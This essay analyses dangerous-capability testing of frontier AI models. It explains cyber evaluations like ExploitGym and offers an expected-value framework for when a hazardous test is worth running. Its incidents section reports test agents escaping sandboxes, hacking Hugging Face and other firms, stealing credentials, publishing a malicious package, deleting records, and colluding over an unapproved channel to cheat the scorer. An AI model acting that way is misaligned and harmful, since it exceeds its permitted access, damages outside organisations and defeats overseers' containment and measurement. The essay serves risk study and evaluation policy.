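# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities: when developers should hold back, and what coordination could change

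## What is a test of a dangerous capability, and how can the test do harm?

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if somebody misused an AI model, or if the model acted against the wishes of its developer, the company that trained it. A capability test, or evaluation, tries to find out whether a model has such an ability or how strong it is. Developers test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because they do not choose every ability these models acquire. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice.

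Many capability tests are like exams, in which the model answers questions about laboratory work and a program marks the answers. In other tests, the model attacks real software, or the tester first removes the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A hazardous test is a capability test with a real chance that running or reporting it will cause harm. Several tests did real damage in 2026.

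### What developers test for, and who does the testing

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, political strategy and weapons acquisition, but in practice developers test mostly for four.

To test a model's capability for cyberattack, testers check whether it can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and move through a network without setting off alarms. In biology and chemistry, they worry that a model could help someone make weapons. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, treats a model that could help an expert create a new biological threat as more dangerous than one that could help a novice create a known threat. One of its tests has 322 questions about virology experiments, many about what went wrong and why. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),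 the safety document for a model released in September 2026, Astra got 55.8 per cent right. A virologist at the 80th percentile of the experts who took the same test scored about 31 per cent.

A model capable of self-replication (Shevlane and colleagues write "self-proliferation") could break out of the computer system it runs on, earn money, acquire computing power and use it to run other AI systems. The remaining capability is AI research. A model that can build or improve AI systems could produce dangerous ones. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent, below the level at which OpenAI would treat it as dangerous in this field.

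*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for misuse. Automated tests are the exams described above and more elaborate versions of them. In expert red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helped. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they capture little of the back-and-forth between a real attacker and a model.

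Developers do much of this testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought that nothing could replace developers' own testing, because their staff know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. Outside evaluators, who add a second opinion, include companies such as Irregular, which tests for cyberattack capabilities, non-profits such as SecureBio and METR, and government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get little time, information or access to the model, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

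### One cyber test from start to finish

ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI runs on its own models, shows the usual steps.

The tester first chooses a task. ExploitGym, for example, consists of 869 known flaws in real software: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model receives the source materials, a description and an input that triggers the fault. The model must use these to write an exploit, an attack that lets it run its own code on a separate target machine.

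Next the tester reduces the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests. The tester wants to know what the model could do for someone who got round them, and a test that left them all in place would mostly measure the safeguards. OpenAI said in a technical report of August 2026 that it ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop high-risk cyber activity in its products. Refusals can greatly distort a score. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct. The higher figure deliberately overstates Astra's ability, but the lower one could easily understate it.

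Because the filters are off, testers confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the internet.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. Testers write better prompts, supply tools, allow many attempts and use more computing power. AISI's work shows how much computing power matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones on the way to stealing data from a protected database. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI allowed it 100 million tokens (the word fragments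 that models read and write) per attempt, and its performance was still rising at that limit.

A score is therefore a lower bound, because somebody with more patience or money might get more out of the same model. A score can also overstate how well the model would do outside the test. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

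A model gets no credit for partial progress in ExploitGym. It must obtain a secret string of characters held on the target machine, which it can do only by running code there. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

The tester then compares the result with a threshold, which is a level of ability at which the developer has committed in advance to act. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. A model that reaches High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI expects one that reaches Critical to open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits of every severity. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

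An ExploitGym score can't settle that, because in ExploitGym the model is told where the flaw is. OpenAI therefore had its experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised but gave no hints. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, but the wording of the threshold ("many" systems, "hardened" targets) leaves room for judgement, and a stricter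 reader could have given Irregular's finding more weight.

The last step is to decide how to respond to the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, and it restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The case for testing is that OpenAI would have had much less reason to take these precautions without the results.

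### Four ways in which a test can do harm

Shevlane and colleagues set out the hazards of testing in 2023, when models were far weaker. Most of what follows starts from their list.

**The model acts on the real world during the test.** While testing GPT-4, an evaluation team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a real worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. The harm was slight. Shevlane and colleagues imagined an extreme case in which a badly run test of self-replication ends with a model that has actually replicated. The sandbox is meant to prevent such outcomes, but it can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in a cyber test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

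**The tester creates a more dangerous model to test it.** For some biology tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of its model, which does not refuse requests. It gave such a version of Astra to SecureBio, which tested, among other things, whether the model could find ways around biosecurity screening. The model produced the first answer to receive full marks from SecureBio on that test, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan would work in practice. Anyone who stole the helpful-only version could use it without first having to get past refusals.

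Some testers go further and train a model to be better at the dangerous task. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between following a standard recipe, such as giving an existing model some extra training, and work novel enough to count as a research contribution. They compare the novel kind to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study it. They suggest that such work may need very high security and its own demanding risk assessment. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because testers who want to know a model's full ability have good reason to try novel methods.

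**Methods or results spread.** An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. A clear example comes from a narrow drug-discovery system, not a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues recount that researchers set the system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the system predicted to be at least as deadly. How dangerous such a list is depends on who can read it.

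A test result can be hazardous even without details. News that a model can do something terrible may prompt others to invest in doing it. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, when, on one view, knowing that the bomb could be built was more useful to a rival than any technical detail. Test questions can also be used to train a dangerous model, and elicitation techniques carry over to similar models, including ones that criminals have. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, counts some work on dangerous capabilities as a matter of mutual interest, since a company or country may want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk. But it adds that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to merely testing for them,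 could be too sensitive to share.

OpenAI withheld the product names, the configurations and how the attacks worked when it described Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system, because some users may not yet have patched their software. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that this kind of secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of a test or compare it with others.

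Leaked or published test material can also spoil a test, because a model that saw the questions in training may pass or fail for the wrong reasons. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, another set of known software flaws, but in one task it could not exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it recalled from training. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The new version was a better measurement, but it also resulted in two new attacks on real software, because Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

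**Results could push rivals to hurry.** Scores on dangerous tasks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a competitor who sees them before release learns something about the coming product. Shevlane and colleagues feared that the competitor might rush its own release, or decide that it had fallen behind and must cut back on safety to catch up. OpenAI gave competitors this kind of information in August 2026, when it announced, weeks before releasing Astra, that the model might be able to attack well-protected systems unaided. Shevlane and colleagues give no example of a rival reacting in the way they feared, so this harm is more conjectural than the others. They propose a modest remedy, in which developers would tell one another when a model has passed a threshold, set the thresholds high enough to reveal little, and withhold the details until release.

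### Why a test before release can come too late

In January 2025 METR argued, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that powerful AI models can do harm before they are released. This makes them unlike most products, such as cars, which harm nobody while the maker tests them before sale. Thieves may steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and do harm with them. Employees may misuse the model in secret. The model itself may pursue aims that nobody gave it, and it could do so during training or while staff use it for their own work. If the model has already been in use for months, a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during that time.

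The risk of theft is the hardest of these to remove. A company can withdraw a product or forbid its staff to use a model, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as they exist. METR wanted developers to keep testing before release and also to test earlier, at the latest before wide internal use. It also wanted them to forecast what a planned model would be able to do and to avoid building models that their protections could not handle.

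Earlier testing does not remove the hazard of the test, because a capability test is a use of the model inside the company, often with fewer safeguards than any customer's version would have. The developer needs the result to know how strongly to confine the model, but must confine it strongly enough before the test begins. Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying smaller or earlier models first and extrapolating from them, which helps, but they conceded that some abilities appear only at larger scale. OpenAI now treats the hazard of testing as its own problem, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to the risks of developing and testing models internally as well as those of releasing them.

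A developer considering a hazardous test therefore has to decide whether to run it at all. When should the developer hold back? Does the answer change if a rival company or another state is likely to run the same test anyway? Could an agreement among developers or government action make holding back the better choice where it would otherwise achieve little?

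## When is a test expected to do more harm than good?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a week of debate on whether to pause AI development. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued against a pause. One of her reasons was that AI safety researchers learn by trying ideas on capable models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4. In the comments, readers discussed some people's expectation that future AI systems will be dangerous in ways that present systems are not. One reader asked whether, if nobody can test this claim yet, everyone should act forever as if it were true.

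One commenter said that a claim about dangerous AI should be treated like any other claim, and tested directly only if the test has a positive expected value. That value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The commenter thought it was consistently negative for dangerous AI, unless someone else is about to do something even more dangerous.

The questioner replied that people should try harder to find safer ways to test such claims. For example, models that deceive clumsily may appear before any that can deceive people without being caught, and researchers could study the clumsy ones at much lower risk. The questioner also thought that giving up on evidence does social harm. If one side thinks the danger is likely, the other thinks it unlikely, and neither can point to a test, they have nothing to show third parties and can only campaign against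 each other.

The commenter agreed that more evidence would be good, but thought developers were gathering it in the easiest way rather than the safest. They argued that when direct evidence is dangerous to get, people should be more willing to change their minds based on indirect evidence. They also warned that reducing uncertainty is progress only if people end up believing the right thing.

The commenter's rule is hard to dispute, but it's much less obvious that the sum is always negative, and the commenter gave no figures. The exchange was also about whether to build a whole kind of AI. A developer who has already trained a model faces a narrower choice, for which the sum is short enough to write down.

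### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer can release a model with its ordinary safeguards or add extra ones. Before any test, the developer assigns probability *p* to the model having a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without the extra safeguards causes a loss *L*. The extra safeguards themselves cause a loss *S*, which includes money, delay and the benefits lost by restricting the model. Assume for now that they prevent *L* completely. A capability test detects a real danger with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm.

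Without the test, the developer can either release the model as it is, at an expected cost of *pL*, or add the safeguards, at a cost of *S*. A sensible developer picks the option with the lower expected cost, so the expected cost without the test is min(*pL*, *S*).

With the test, the developer adds the safeguards only when the test finds a danger. This happens with probability *ps* and costs *S* each time. The test misses a danger with probability *p*(1 − *s*), and the developer then releases a dangerous model and suffers the loss *L*. If the model is harmless, the developer pays nothing. The value of information is how much better the developer expects to do with the test result than without it:

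value of information = min(*pL*, *S*) − [*psS* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*]

A hazardous test has a probability *h* of causing an accident that does damage *D*. The developer should run the test only if the value of information is greater than the expected damage, *hD*, plus the ordinary cost of testing, such as staff and computing power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous (*p* = 0.2) and that the test is free to run and detects 90 per cent of dangerous models (*s* = 0.9). In any unit of harm, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 1,000 (*L*), and adding safeguards causes a loss of 100 (*S*). Without the test, the developer would add safeguards and lose 100, because releasing the model without them has an expected loss of 200. With the test, the expected loss is 38, of which 18 comes from safeguards and 20 from dangers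 the test misses, so testing saves 62. If testing also carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident that does damage of 1,000, the expected damage is 20, and testing still has an expected net benefit of 42. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, the expected damage is 100, and testing has an expected net loss of 38.

The answer also depends on what the developer believed beforehand:

| Probability of danger before the test | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of information | Net gain if *h* = 0.02 | Net gain if *h* = 0.1 |
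|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.9 | 8.1 | −11.9 | −91.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 19 | 81 | +61 | −19 |
| 20% | 100 | 38 | 62 | +42 | −38 |
| 50% | 100 | 95 | 5 | −15 | −95 |

When the chance of danger is 50 per cent, the test is worth only 5. The developer would add the safeguards anyway, so the test could save their cost only by giving a clean result. But when danger is this likely, a clean result often means the test has missed it. The surer a developer already is that the model is dangerous, the less the test can change the decision. The test also adds little when the developer is nearly certain that the model is harmless, because the developer will release it and the test will seldom show otherwise. The test is worth most at 10 per cent, where the two options cost the same.

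This explains part of the disagreement on the forum. A direct test looks much more worthwhile to someone who is unsure about the danger than to someone already convinced of it, who expects to learn little and risk a lot.

The formula also implies that a test is never worth more than *S*, because it can't save more than the developer would have spent or lost without it. If the expected damage from an accident is greater than the cost of the safeguards, the developer should hold back, whatever the value of *p*. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident, no row of the table shows a gain. The commenter's pessimism is therefore right wherever good safeguards are cheap and accidents are bad, but wrong in some other cases. For example, *S* is large if the only effective safeguard is to withhold a very useful model. With *S* and *L* ten times higher and everything else the same, the test that lost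 38 gains 520.

Doctors have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that Pauker and colleagues described two thresholds in 1980, and that a test makes sense only when the probability of disease lies between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. With a 2 per cent chance of an accident, the developer in the example should release the model without testing it if *p* is below about 2.5 per cent, add the safeguards without testing the model if *p* is above about 42 per cent, and test in between.

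The medical formula, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out in full, also includes false alarms. If the test wrongly flags one in ten harmless models, the developer with *p* = 0.2 wastes 8 on unnecessary safeguards, and the value of the test falls from 62 to 54. With *p* = 0.5, the same false alarm rate reduces the value from 5 to zero.

### A result that changes no decision

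The value of a test's information comes entirely from the chance that it will change what the developer does. If the developer will release the model or add the safeguards whatever the test finds, the information has no value, and even a tiny chance of an accident means the test is expected to do more harm than good. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states the same rule for medicine, where a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient.

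*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers start with the decision the test is meant to inform. In its main example, somebody must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help programmers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. Once that decision is defined, the testers work out which attacks to worry about, which abilities those attacks need, and what score counts as dangerous. Many tests probably start instead with a task that is interesting to measure.

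A developer may also intend to act on a result and then fail to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may misunderstand what a detected capability means, or let other priorities override an accurate finding. If the developer in the example ignores half of all alarms, the effect is the same as halving *s* from 0.9 to 0.45. The test is then worthless, because a developer who knew it would do this would do better to add the safeguards without testing. A company that wants to justify a hazardous test therefore needs to say beforehand what it will do in response to each possible result, and to have some way of holding itself to that.

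A test can also inform decisions other than release. A cyber test can show a developer which protections to build, or reveal flaws that software makers can repair. The result may also help people outside the company, such as a government preparing its own defences. Belrose argues that researchers use feedback from one model to make the next one safer. The formula leaves out these benefits, so it can undervalue a test. A developer can fairly add them, provided it can name who will act on the result and how.

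OpenAI's work on Astra shows how a test can become less valuable over time. The company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and was strengthening its protections. After that, a test confirming the level could still affect how tightly OpenAI restricted the model, but the largest decision no longer depended on the result.

A developer should also compare the test with other tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing an evaluation's informational value against its burden and, where the two are clearly out of balance, choosing a less effective but less burdensome evaluation. The burden it describes falls mostly on the company that must carry out the evaluation, but the same logic applies to accidents. In the example, a harmless test that finds only 80 per cent of dangers is worth 44, slightly more than the hazardous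 test that finds 90 per cent and has a 2 per cent chance of an accident.

### How often do tests miss a danger?

The example assumed that the test finds nine dangers out of ten, which may be too optimistic. The *Singapore Consensus* states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. One reason is that testers often have to measure a substitute for the capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers check whether the model can help someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

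*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how tests detect or miss a dangerous AI system. The model puts all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the paper's illustrations. Each level has a detection rate, which is higher where testers have more or better tests. An AI system can't pass a test for a level of danger above its own, but it may fail to show a danger it has. The testers' estimate is the highest level they detect, so it is a lower bound on the system's actual level.

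A developer who sets a threshold on this scale wants to know when a system has crossed it. The chance that every test misses the crossing depends on the sum of the detection rates over all levels between the threshold and the system's true level. It equals *e* (about 2.718) raised to minus that sum. With a rate of 0.5 per level and five levels to cover, the chance of a miss is *e*<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 8 per cent. A system that has only just crossed is much easier to miss, because few tests fall between the threshold and its true level.

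Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 and compared a weak set of tests with one whose detection rate was four times higher. The weak set did surprisingly well as long as its tests covered the whole scale evenly. It noticed the crossing later than the strong set did, but missed it entirely in just under 10 per cent of cases. The researchers then cut the detection rate sharply above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The weak set missed the crossing in 40 per cent of cases, and the strong set in about 10 per cent. When they moved the threshold up into the thinly tested region, both sets missed the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time.

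Those differences are large enough to determine whether a hazardous test is worth running. If the developer's test misses 10 per cent of dangers, it is worth 62, as before. If it misses 40 per cent, it is worth 8, which is less than the expected harm from a 2 per cent chance of an accident. If it misses 80 per cent, its true value is zero, because a developer who knew how poor the test was would add the safeguards anyway. The formula gives a negative number in this case only because it assumes that the developer trusts a clean result.

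The percentages are illustrative. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms, and they admit that their model's assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also found it hard to infer detection rates from published tests of real AI systems. Their point about where tests are needed seems more robust. Testing only around the abilities of today's models leaves the developer badly informed about the next ones, and testing only near a distant threshold hides the trend towards it, so they recommend dividing the budget between the two.

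They also expect competition to make detection worse. Companies in a hurry to release spend less on new tests, and this most affects the tests for the most severe dangers. Because the early tests were good, the estimates may stay accurate for a while and then quickly become inaccurate. Under a tight deadline, staff may also dismiss a first warning as a false alarm and put their remaining effort into justifying that decision. If this is right, tests are least reliable for the dangers that would be worst to miss.

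### Small chances of very large accidents

So far we have assumed that an accident is about as bad as releasing a dangerous model. But it could be much worse, for example if a self-replication test ended with a model that nobody could shut down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. The product *hD* reflects this because it multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage. A one-in-a-million chance is negligible if the damage is 1,000 but decisive if it is a billion.

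A developer might reply that its precautions make an accident almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very small stated probability deserves suspicion. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

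P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The real risk is a thousand times greater than the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake.

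Mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which some people feared could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, but the argument had around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. They repaired the argument, and the corrected risk was still tiny.

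The physicists who planned the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 were highly capable and knew that the stakes were high, but they badly underestimated its yield. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

When the stated chance of a disaster is extremely small, almost all that matters is whether the argument behind it is sound. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be nearly that sure that a chain of physical reasoning contains no error.

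In an AI test, the argument that could be flawed is the developer's argument that the sandbox will contain the model. Suppose an accident would do damage of 1,000,000 and the developer calculates its chance as 1 in 100,000. The expected damage is 10, and the test in the example still has an expected net gain of 52. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and that a flaw would lead to an accident one time in ten. The chance of an accident rises to about 1 in 1,000 and the expected damage to about 1,010, so the test has an expected net loss of almost 950. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is hardly pessimistic, given that OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026.

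Ord and colleagues allow that safety arguments can sometimes be relied on. Adding a second argument that is independent of the first reduces the chance that both fail. They praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider because it gave three separate reasons for thinking the machine safe, each of which would still count if the ones before it were wrong. They also suggest having one team of experts assess the risk as objectively as possible while another tries to show that there is a danger, and then having the teams criticise each other's work. Independence is harder to achieve in a sandbox than it looks. If a firewall and a monitoring system both depend on the model not finding an unknown flaw in the software they run on, the model could defeat both by finding one.

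Very large harms can follow from testing or from not testing, but in the simple version of the choice they don't cancel out. If *L* is 1,000,000 and the extra safeguards work, the developer should adopt them at a cost of 100 and skip the test. Even a clean result would leave a 2.4 per cent chance of danger, which is far too high to justify going without them. The higher stakes therefore make the safeguards more attractive and the test worthless. This changes if the safeguards may fail. A developer that can't tell whether its safeguards would work against a given model, or which ones it needs, may have to learn more about what the model can do, and then the higher stakes also favour testing. I expect most real disputes about hazardous tests to depend on this uncertainty about safeguards.

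An older worry is that such reasoning would forbid everything, since any action might have some tiny chance of ending the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. A cyber test with the safeguards off is different, because people can describe in detail how it might go wrong. Price adds that experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

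### Are these numbers only guesses?

Nobody knows the value of *p*, *h* or *D*. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to a similar use of numbers in debates about whether AI could wipe out humanity. They call it pseudo-quantification, in which speculation gains authority from being expressed as a percentage.

The objection has some force here, because estimates of a risk can differ widely. They did for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. In the example, with accident damage of 10,000, the managers' figure would give an expected damage of 0.1 and the engineers' figure 100. The test would go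 ahead under the first figure but not the second. A developer eager to release its model could choose an estimate of *h* that gives the result it wants, and the formula would make that choice look rigorous.

Price draws a different lesson from *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but their judgement was informed, and the managers should have listened to it. People managing risk often have to derive imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgement. When they must choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have nothing better to work with. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that stated probabilities also make people accountable, because others can check later whose forecasts were accurate. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting site, so she has an interest in the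 answer, but the point is sound. It is much easier to show that a developer was wrong if it wrote down "2 per cent" before a series of tests than if it wrote "we consider the risk acceptable".

Experience in medicine suggests that precise thresholds may be hard to set. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have tried several times to quantify the probability at which a doctor should start treatment, but still have no agreed method. Doctors use the threshold framework anyway because it helps them identify tests that can't affect what they do.

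Developers can use the formula in the same way, by asking how wrong their guesses would have to be to change the answer. In the original example, the test is worth running as long as the chance of an accident is below 6.2 per cent. An expert who thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent and one who thinks it is 3 per cent should both agree to the test. If their guesses range from 3 to 15 per cent, the formula can't show whether to run the test, and the developer needs better evidence about how often such tests cause accidents.

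## What harm have tests done so far?

Most public evidence about accidents comes from cyber tests in 2026. In the months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI also reported that models had gone beyond their tests and acted against real organisations or people.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test described earlier, on several models. A research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with full safeguards, also took part. In the test, both had reduced safeguards and no direct access to the internet.

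On 8 July, some agents (copies of a model that work through a long task by themselves) found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. OpenAI later reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of source code. Within 13 hours of first running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

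Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, with passwords that were already exposed online. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services. It had also told the software's maker about the previously unknown flaws that its models exploited.

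Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it did not know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got online. The company linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

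OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet, which they should not have been able to access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the internal network, but the staff on duty advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal service, and investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again a day later.

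The test also failed as a measurement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a channel that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating. This effort was unnecessary. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the scoring program did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve any agent's score.

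### One contractor and four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total.

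All six runs took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, the contractor that later ran the tests of Astra described above. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages, but the model obtained one firm's credentials and used them to enter that firm's live database. In the third test,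 an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In a later assessment of the models' conduct, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a set of records, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cyberattack, and found no other case as serious as these four. The same assessment shows that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records.

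Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with the contractor Irregular. OpenAI's case is separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own environment. Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. According to the news site ComplexDiscovery, Meta had not confirmed a further report that the model altered that company's internal systems.

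When a journalist asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other clients were affected, the firm declined to answer because its investigation was continuing (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). At least one other client was affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Irregular had told four developers about the problem in late July, and that Google was the last of them to disclose it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the breaches to a few interactions in which internet access was unintentionally available.

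### AISI's test with open internet access

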